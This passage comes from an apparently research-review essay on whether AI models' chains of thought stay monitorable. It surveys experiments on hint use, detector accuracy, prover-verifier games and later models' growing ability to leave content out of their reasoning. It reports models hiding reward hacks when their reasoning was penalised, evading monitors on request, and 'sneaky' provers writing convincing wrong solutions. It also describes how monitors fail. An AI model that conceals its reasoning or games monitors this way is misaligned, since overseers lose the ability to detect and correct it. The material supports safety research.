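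A monitor usually has only the one chain of thought that the model wrote before acting, so the 90% figure is less reassuring for monitoring than it sounds. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava show that a model can omit a fact without lying, but an overseer may still need that fact.

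### METR's reply: make the hint harder

Anthropic had acknowledged that its tasks did not require a chain of thought, and METR built its 2025 reply around this point. It gave models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue, and METR could choose clues that the model could not work out without writing out its reasoning.

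METR counted reasoning as faithful if the model either admitted using the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures. Under a stricter rule that required mentioning the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. But the looser rule is closer to what a monitor needs, because the steps can reveal the behaviour even if the model misdescribes them.

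METR found that faithfulness was higher with harder clues. Anthropic found that it tended to be lower on harder questions, but the hints in its experiments stayed easy as the questions got harder, so a model could still use them without writing anything. Monitoring depends on whether the model needs to write to carry out the behaviour that the monitor is looking for.

METR also tested a detector that saw the problem and the model's reasoning but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on very easy clues. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to defeat it. One of their prompts made a model write like a caveman and claim to feel answers from the stars, but the model still showed its arithmetic, and its odd style exposed the attempt.

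These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The honest runs used easier problems than the runs with clues, so the detector may have learned to recognise problem difficulty. METR also had to push models to use the clues, which probably made their reasoning stranger and easier to detect. A detector that clears 96.2% of honest runs would also raise about 38,000 false alarms per million honest runs.

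### Which objections survive

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) have since repeated this kind of test on eleven newer models from six families, using a similar design from Google DeepMind. All of the models followed simple hints more often than chance, often without saying so. When a hint required calculation, the rate of secretly following it fell close to chance for most models. The experiment can't show whether a model was unable to work out a hint or was just less inclined to use it.

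The objection based on unfaithfulness is therefore much weaker for misconduct that needs sustained calculation or planning, as long as the model can't do that work without writing it out. A safety argument based on one model's need to write could fail for another. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiplication hints by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Models often wrote out the work even when they didn't need to, but training against a monitor could remove that habit.

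The objection still holds for simple behaviour. METR itself expects that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it takes an applicant's sex or race into account, flatters the user, or behaves slightly differently when it is being tested. Reading may also miss a single destructive command. METR suggests making some of these acts harder, for example by questioning two copies of a model separately so that they would have to agree on a lie.

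A hard task does not remove the problem either. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, asked models to diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. They kept cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's answers many times with and without it. The smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced is:

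R = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the detail

If accuracy is 50% with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, among cases where the detail had a clear effect, this minimum share averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The model's reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

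The team then took chains of thought that the model had written without the detail, and added the detail to the record only once the model had settled on an answer. Adding it this late produced just 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The details therefore seem to have worked mostly by steering the reasoning as the model wrote it, in a way a reader would not have noticed. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will become reliable only when a behaviour needs a long enough run of steps devoted mainly to it. Their experiments involved no deliberate concealment and no model above 31 billion parameters, so they don't show that a frontier model could hide a plan for sabotage in the same way.

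To detect influences like these, an overseer may not need to read the text or the model's internal states. A company worried about bias in hiring can change the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes, much as Bürger and colleagues did with patient records. This works less well for sabotage, because the overseer may not know what to change and a single attempt could be enough to cause harm.

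None of these replies shows what a capable model's reasoning would look like if it had learned to hide its plans. METR tried to elicit concealment only with prompts, and says its results don't prove the models were incapable of it. Potts is right that a safety plan should not depend on models staying bad at concealment. But the tasks that most urgently need another safeguard are the dangerous ones a given model can already do without writing out its reasoning, and finding them is a job for legibility research.

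## Does readable reasoning cost capability or add to it?

Models solve hard problems much better when they can write out their reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Making that reasoning easier to read or monitor is a further step that could make the model more or less capable. If it makes the model more capable, legibility research has a large capability spillover, and companies will adopt the results without encouragement. If it makes the model less capable, there is little spillover, but companies may not use the results unless customers, regulators or a shared standard push them to.

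Suppose a funder is choosing between two methods that nobody else would have invented, each with a safety gain of 10 if every developer uses it. The first also improves models, so every developer adopts it, and its capability spillover is 4. The second makes models slightly worse, so only a quarter of developers adopt it, and it has no spillover. By the earlier rule, the first is worth 10 − 4k, where k is the harm per unit of capability, and the second is worth 2.5. The first is better as long as k is below about 1.9.

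### Making solutions easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions have to be easy to check. The work, done at OpenAI shortly before companies began selling reasoning models, used models from the GPT-4 family and only grade-school maths problems.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

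The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier pre-trained with about a thousandth as much compute. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which of the prover's solutions were correct. The prover then trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong ones that did. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, but then calculated five times nine as 36. The verifier trained on such solutions in the next round, so the prover had to find a new way to fool it.

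By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The prover had also improved at maths, but only half as much as a model rewarded for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model that only had to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

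The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not tune the training settings for each verifier size, so poor settings could also explain these failures.

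The experiment may overstate how much legibility reduces capability, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear proof. Kim and Lee tried this with a small open model. The solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. A model they trained with a method similar to the original game scored only 22.3%, which they say may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

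Translation may therefore make answers checkable without losing accuracy, but it does not give a monitor a reliable account of how the solver reached them. Kim and Lee reward their translator for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's final answer, and that reward doesn't require the translation to describe the solver's reasoning. If a coding agent cheated, such a translator could write a tidy argument for the result and leave out the cheating. Kirchner and colleagues also note that their kind of legibility lets a reader verify a solution without knowing how the model found it. Their experiment is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make text harder to follow, but weak evidence about how much capability a reasoning model loses by staying monitorable.

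### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* addresses that cost more directly. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 task settings, and OpenAI sorts them by the three methods described earlier. Intervention tests change the model's input, process tests use problems with few valid solutions, and outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can detect by other means. In a process test, for example, experts list the theorems that can solve a maths problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.

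Some of the tests involve no misbehaviour, so they will remain usable if better-aligned models stop cheating in experiments. But OpenAI does not know how well these tests predict monitoring failures in real use.

The score introduced earlier, which applies to all three types, is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, whereas averaging the two rates would give it 0.5. A monitor that flags a random share q of cases scores q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25.

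Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Guan and colleagues estimate the share of answers that the hint caused, using the same method that Bürger and colleagues used for details in patient records. The test doesn't require the monitor to attribute the remaining answers to the hint.

The score is useful for comparing models as long as the monitor stays the same, but it does not show whether a monitor is good enough for a company to use. If one run in a thousand is bad, the monitor that scores 0.72 will raise about 125 false alarms for each bad run it catches.

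### The monitorability tax

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Longer reasoning also tends to make a model more capable, so on this evidence a company that lets a given model think for longer can expect it to be both more capable and easier to monitor. The main drawback is that longer thinking takes more computing.

Making the model larger has a different effect, because a larger model does more computation for each token and so can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained a series of models in which the largest used about a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems, then tested it at many levels of reasoning effort so they could compare large and small models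 that were equally capable.

In these comparisons, a smaller model reasoning for longer can often match a larger one reasoning at low effort and be easier to monitor. The extra computing the smaller model uses is one form of the monitorability tax.

If the company has a fixed amount of computing, the tax is a small loss of capability instead of extra computing. The company could use the extra computing to let the large model think for longer, which would make that model more capable and probably easier to monitor too. Compared with this option, the smaller model is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor.

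In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 100 units of computing per token and needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question, for a total of 100,000 units. A small model, the more monitorable option, uses 10 units per token but needs 15,000 tokens, for a total of 150,000 units, or 50% more. If the small model generates tokens three times as fast, it takes five times as long to answer. Guan and colleagues did not count this delay, which could matter more than the extra computing in a product such as a voice assistant.

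The finding is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The researchers trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well. They also tested capability on subjects close to the training subjects, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The results date from December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than the models of that time. If a company wanted to match Astra with a smaller model that is easier to monitor, the tax might be much higher, or no smaller model might be able to match it.

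Some ways of improving monitorability don't reduce the model's capability. A company can use a stronger monitor or let the monitor reason for longer, and OpenAI found that extra monitor reasoning helped more when the monitor could see the chain of thought. The company can also ask the model follow-up questions only when a run looks suspicious. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's reasoning in response to these questions was more useful to the monitor than its answers alone. These methods work only if the original model's reasoning is still readable, so they make that readability more valuable to preserve.

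Reinforcement learning did not obviously make reasoning harder to monitor either. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little as training continued. Two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training, but they raise the possibility that ordinary capability training makes reasoning more monitorable even when no one is trying to.

### When reinforcement learning improves monitorability

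In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied when this happens. They took two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, that could already write long chains of thought, and trained copies of each by reinforcement learning on maths, code, science, instruction-following tasks, or mixtures of these. They rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and calculated g-mean² for a larger model that read the reasoning.

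Most of the gains came in the first 300 training steps. These are the average changes in g-mean² for the two models, on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
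| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps, and some checkpoints will look good by chance. Later changes also look smaller because they are measured from that peak. Still, the kind of training data clearly mattered. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made it considerably harder to monitor on code and slightly harder to monitor on science.

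Instruction-following tasks ask a model to obey precise rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Adding 600 steps of this training after 600 steps on the other subjects raised the larger model's best score to 0.639, compared with 0.542 for training on the other subjects alone. The smaller model's best score rose from 0.420 to 0.566. The comparison models trained for only 800 steps, rather than 1,200, so extra training might explain part of the gain. Companies already do a lot of instruction training, so they would probably get much of this benefit without a safety grant. But learning to follow precise rules about text might also increase CoT controllability, which would be bad for monitoring, and the study's measures would not detect it.

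The link between monitorability and capability was weak and inconsistent. As the smaller model's capability rose, its monitorability rose on maths but tended to fall on most other subjects. As the larger model's capability rose, its monitorability fell on maths and rose on code. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model easier to monitor but considerably worse at other tasks.

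Two further experiments with the smaller model used only maths. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the model's maximum response length during training, it became slightly more capable, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding about longer reasoning, because they varied how long trained models thought, while Xiong and colleagues changed the training itself. Training on problems that the model usually got wrong gave an average monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easier problems, and produced a much less capable model. The model rarely earned a reward on the hard problems, so it had little to learn from.

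This seems to be partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. On medical questions, versions of the smaller model with less varied responses were much easier to monitor, with a correlation of −0.82 between variation and monitorability. Familiar patterns may simply be easier for a monitor to read.

The more monitorable models also drew more heavily on the question when writing their reasoning and answers, and their answers often drew less on the reasoning. This is worrying because the hints were in the question, so a model that relies heavily on the question may mention a hint more often, and score well, even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer. As a check, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a chain of thought to see whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with g-mean² in the 4-billion-parameter model, but less consistently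 in the smaller one. The gain in monitorability therefore seems real for some small models and some data, but it is not evidence that more capable models will generally be easier to monitor.

### Testing for correlation with capability

*Safetywashing* gives a method for checking whether a safety measure rises with capability across many models. The method takes a group of models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and puts each benchmark on the same scale. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, this combination captured about 71% of the variation in their scores, so it serves as a single capability score. The last step is to rank the models by this score and by the safety measure, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

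In the study, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly may mostly be measuring capability. Correlations below 40% counted as low. MT-Bench, which rates how helpful a model's answers are, correlated with capability at 78.7%. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to resist them less. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. None measured monitorability, because the study excluded transparency, which lacked established benchmarks.

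Researchers could now use *Monitoring Monitorability* to fill that gap by running the same tests with the same monitor on a few dozen models, then comparing the g-mean² scores with a capability score. They would need the raw chains of thought, which limits outsiders mostly to open-weight models unless companies cooperate. They would also have to account for missing results, because a model that ignores a hint gives the monitor nothing to detect.

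The length of reasoning could even change the sign of the correlation. The following scores are invented, but they fit the pattern that Guan and colleagues found:

| Model and setting | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, short reasoning | 40 | 0.60 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 60 | 0.75 |
| Large model, short reasoning | 60 | 0.55 |
| Large model, long reasoning | 80 | 0.70 |

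When a small model and a larger, more capable one both use short reasoning, the larger one is harder to monitor. But if the larger model uses long reasoning while the small one uses short reasoning, the larger one is easier to monitor. A study that ran each model at its default reasoning length might therefore reflect differences in the defaults more than differences between the models. Researchers should test each model at several reasoning lengths and report all the results.

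To measure legibility, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models gradually longer portions of reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. A trace that skips steps only a strong model can fill in should help a weak model less. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked second to last for helpfulness.

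This result is suggestive but fragile. Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and produced the most helpful traces. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between average accuracy and overall helpfulness is only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance. The helpfulness measure also has a narrower purpose than g-mean². It tests whether a trace helps someone solve a problem, which is useful for checking maths but may not help much in detecting whether the model is cheating.

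### Why a correlation does not show what a project causes

Even with a precise correlation, a funder could not predict what a particular project would do. Models differ in ways that could affect both monitorability and capability, such as size, training data and developer, so the two could be correlated even if making a model more monitorable had no effect on its capability.

*Safetywashing* gives an example of this from AI. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. Across language models, it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it looks like a measure of capability. But researchers may be able to use it to measure calibration alone if they compare ways of adjusting the same model's confidence. A project could therefore improve a safety measure that is strongly correlated with capability without making any model more capable.

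A low correlation doesn't guarantee a small spillover either. Even if monitorability and capability were unrelated across models, a developer who reads a trace and fixes a faulty reward could still produce a better agent. A project that only measures monitorability doesn't change any model, so the correlation can't be used to estimate its direct effect. The correlation is more useful for forecasting. If monitorability rose strongly with capability, the problem might shrink without outside help, and p would be high. If monitorability fell as capability rose, there would be more reason to fund work on it now.

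To find out a training method's effects, researchers need to train copies of one model with and without the method, using the same amount of computing, and measure each copy's capability and monitorability. They should repeat the training several times, since a single run may be unusual. The prover-verifier experiments come close, but they measured the legibility of solutions, not monitorability. Even a perfect experiment would leave out what happens after publication, such as competitors adopting the method or customers trusting agents with more work.

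### The effect of each kind of project

These are the likely effects of the five kinds of legibility project on what models can do. They leave out wider deployment, which could add to capability in every case.

| Kind of project | Effect on capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring monitorability | None directly, slightly positive indirectly | Strong for the direct effect, weak for the indirect one |
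| Preserving readable reasoning | Usually negative | Moderate |
| Training models to be more monitorable | Negative, neutral or positive, depending on the method | Moderate for small models, weak for frontier models |
| Analysing reasoning traces | Positive | Strong for the sign, weak for the size |
| Making reasoning readable for users | Close to zero | Weak |

Measuring a model's reasoning doesn't directly change the model, but developers can learn from the results. For example, probes revealed when a model could stop reasoning early. Nobody has shown that such findings have sped up AI progress much.

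Preserving readable reasoning usually means giving up a useful training signal, a more efficient architecture or the convenience of a larger model. Guan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is the best evidence for this tradeoff, but they trained each model only once. Architectures that put more reasoning into text might be an exception, though the results so far are too weak to tell. In the rule, a loss of capability makes C negative, which counts in a project's favour. This benefit would be small if only a few careful companies accepted the loss, because less careful ones could continue at full speed.

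Training models to reason readably has had mixed effects on capability. The original prover-verifier game greatly reduced accuracy, and instruction-following training made one small model worse at other tasks. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that post-training for monitorability preserved or improved performance on two standard benchmarks. A funder should therefore ask for a controlled test of capability before backing a training method at scale, and should not assume that a method meant to improve monitorability will make a model less capable.

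Trace analysis has the clearest positive effect on capability, because finding out why an agent failed is a normal part of improving it. The size of the effect is unknown.

Having a separate model rewrite the reasoning for users has little effect on capability, since the original model stays the same. Training a model to reason readably may slightly reduce its capability, as DeepSeek's language reward did in coding.

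## Will reasoning stay readable, and can research keep it so?

Research on monitoring chains of thought is more valuable the longer models keep writing their plans in readable text. They could stop in two ways. A model might become able to do dangerous work without writing out its reasoning, which researchers track by measuring no-CoT capability. Or it might learn to keep the incriminating parts out of its reasoning, which researchers try to foresee by testing CoT controllability. The second danger looked remote in March 2026, but both measures had risen sharply by December.

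### Low control in March, and a warning in May

In OpenAI's March tests, no frontier model followed an instruction about its chain of thought in more than 15.4% of traces. OpenAI also found that models had less control over their reasoning when they thought for longer and after reinforcement learning. During one run of reinforcement learning on maths, the score of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten. Companies were increasing both thinking time and reinforcement learning, so ordinary development seemed to be protecting the chain of thought.

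The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the instructions. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also ran an automated search for prompts that would give models more control, but the prompts it found worked poorly on new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

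However, larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. OpenAI did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and it treated the test as an early warning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was less reassured. In May, its report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It concluded that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode without intervention. Oversight currently benefits from models reasoning in text and being poor at gaming tests, but developers could lose both advantages as they change their methods. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, counts more than twenty ways this could happen. It adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties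 that oversight relies on, so some losses could go unnoticed.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning and whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. Interviews can't settle either question, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, provided some measurements.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra compares how often models followed an instruction about their reasoning when the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Comparing chains of similar length makes sense because longer ones are harder for a model to control. But the comparison probably understates the change, since Astra also writes less, so more of its reasoning is short enough for it to control.

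Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less evidence even when the model has no reason to hide anything. In tests that gave models no incentive to evade the monitor, OpenAI found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in earlier models' reasoning. When researchers asked recent models to evade monitoring, the models succeeded more often than their predecessors, although OpenAI found no successful evasion on tasks that Astra could not do without a chain of thought. OpenAI warns in the system card that if future models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

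Outsiders had already noticed the change. In a post that TNW quotes, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning.

OpenAI attributed the loss to Astra's greater capability. Korbak, who still worked there, cited a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture changes and direct pressure on the chain of thought as causes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works, and says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

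Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Two are gains in capability: better pre-training makes models much smarter before they write any reasoning, and models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. The third is a change in how people use models. Modern agents interrupt their reasoning to write to a person, consult another agent or use a tool. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes them harder to separate from the unsupervised reasoning around them. For example, if an agent drafts a note to a colleague halfway through a long plan, training that improves the note may also change how the agent writes the plan.

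### Recurrent depth and other suspects

A news report on 1 September had suggested a different explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a story in The Information, which reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth.

An ordinary transformer runs each token's calculation through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs it through some of those layers more than once before choosing the next token. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times does 100 layers' worth of sequential work per token, with no extra weights. It can therefore take more steps between one readable word and the next. But a fixed number of loops increases this hidden depth only by a fixed factor, so it is much less worrying than a design that passes hidden results from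 token to token for as long as the model runs.

OpenAI says that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability has been minimal. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. The debate also confused how much a model computes before each word with whether OpenAI hides the words from customers. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. TNW reports that Pachocki worried "confused reporting" could itself start a race, with competitors adding many more loops because they believed loops explained Astra's success.

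Critics suspected other causes. One was recent training data, which may include a lot of text about how AI companies read chains of thought, and a model could learn from that text what to leave out. Another was reinforcement learning, because Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in OLMo.

A company may also grade chains of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The incident shows how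 easily a company can break its own rule, but it doesn't explain Astra.

Google's models give the best reason to doubt that capability alone determines how much control a model has over its chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before OpenAI's test existed, had more control than any model current in October 2026. Even Google's weaker models tend to have more control than OpenAI's. If control simply followed capability, an older model would not be ahead of Astra. Something in how each company trains its models must matter a great deal, though nobody outside the companies can yet say what it is.

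### What pre-training does to written reasoning

By November, OpenAI had a more detailed account, which linked no-CoT capability to architecture as well as to better pre-training, and controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated text. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up.

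This fits Pachocki's essay better than Korbak's short explanation, since developers choose the architecture and training data. It also qualifies the hopeful finding from March. The OLMo run used only maths, where nothing rewards a model for following rules about its wording. Companies train their products on much more varied tasks, many of which reward following such rules. The kind of reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the amount, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' small models.

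The link with pre-training is the hardest part to escape. Developers judge a pre-trained model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four options. If it raises those probabilities to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2.

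Lower perplexity plausibly brings more silent reasoning because people leave out steps when they write. A web page may give "347 × 286 =" and then the product, with no working. A model can predict those digits well only if it can do the multiplication within its layers, using a single pass for each token. Pre-training rewards this skill wherever writers have skipped the working.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that the perplexity of a base model (one fresh from pre-training) correlates strongly with what its finished versions can do without a chain of thought. Draganover asks every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. That would be useful even if the correlation does not establish causation. A company knows a base model's perplexity before it starts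 reinforcement learning, so it could predict which tasks the finished model would be able to do without a chain of thought and plan other safeguards for them.

Draganover also thinks architecture can add to the effect. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above a trend line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark. OpenAI included Astra in its own trend line, which makes the model look less unusual. If the line without Astra is right, better prediction explains only part of Astra's gain, and recurrent depth becomes a more likely cause. But a trend line fitted to few models can make a new one look like an extreme outlier, and benchmark problems leaking into the training data would produce the same jump.

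### What AISI measured in December

AISI's work on the subject in May was mostly forecasting. On 2 December it followed up with results from its own testing of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The clearest figure is for maths without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra itself takes far less time. AISI gave OpenAI an earlier estimate for the system card, with a warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

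Even if the figure is right, it does not mean that Astra can silently plan 40 minutes of sabotage. A competition problem fits into a few lines, whereas an agent sabotaging a research project has to keep track of many files, people and earlier actions. It may still need notes for that long after it can solve maths problems without them. The figure is better evidence of the direction and speed of change than of the level of ability at which the danger begins.

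AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Monitoring may therefore remain most reliable on long tasks, as its supporters have long argued. The test used explicit instructions, so it does not show how often models leave content out without being told to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight matters more as agents take on longer work with less supervision. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

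### How pressure on the reasoning backfires

Developers cause some of the damage to readability themselves. Google found a small example in an old training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

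In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although the runs were small. OpenAI's accidental grading did no such visible harm, perhaps because the pressure was weaker, so developers can't assume either outcome.

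Reasoning can become less revealing even when graders never see it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, finds two ways this can happen when training is based on outputs alone. One is the familiar risk that a model trained to give safe-looking answers will also make its reasoning look safe. The other arises because each token depends on the ones before it. Innocent-sounding reasoning makes an innocent-sounding answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper tests a remedy for each problem, and both help.

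Developers may be able to predict some of these problems. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the output, by whether they push the model in the same direction. If the reasoning that scores well also leads to a good output, training strengthens honest, useful text. If the model can earn the output reward only by doing something that the reasoning reward punishes, it has an incentive to hide that work. The classification predicted how monitorability changed in two sets of experiments, one on code and one on tracking coin flips. A company could use such a framework to check its rewards before an expensive run, with almost no loss of capability.

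### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Avoiding harmful pressure can at best preserve existing readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an October 2026 paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, presents a method meant to increase it. The method trains the chain of thought directly, but without telling the model what a monitor is looking for.

The idea is to reward reasoning from which one can predict what the model will do. In the language of information theory, the method increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, and an output after each. The reward for chain i is:

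reward = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln (average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n chains)]

The first probability is that of output oᵢ after its own chain. The average is taken over the same output's probability after each of the chains. Suppose the model writes four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, and the term in brackets is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the term would be zero, because reading the chain would not help you predict the output.

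Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, which directs training at the rest. They also penalise the model if a given chain of thought starts leading to different outputs than before. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which, say, "carefully" meant it was about to cheat.

To test the method, they needed models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, and they made three.

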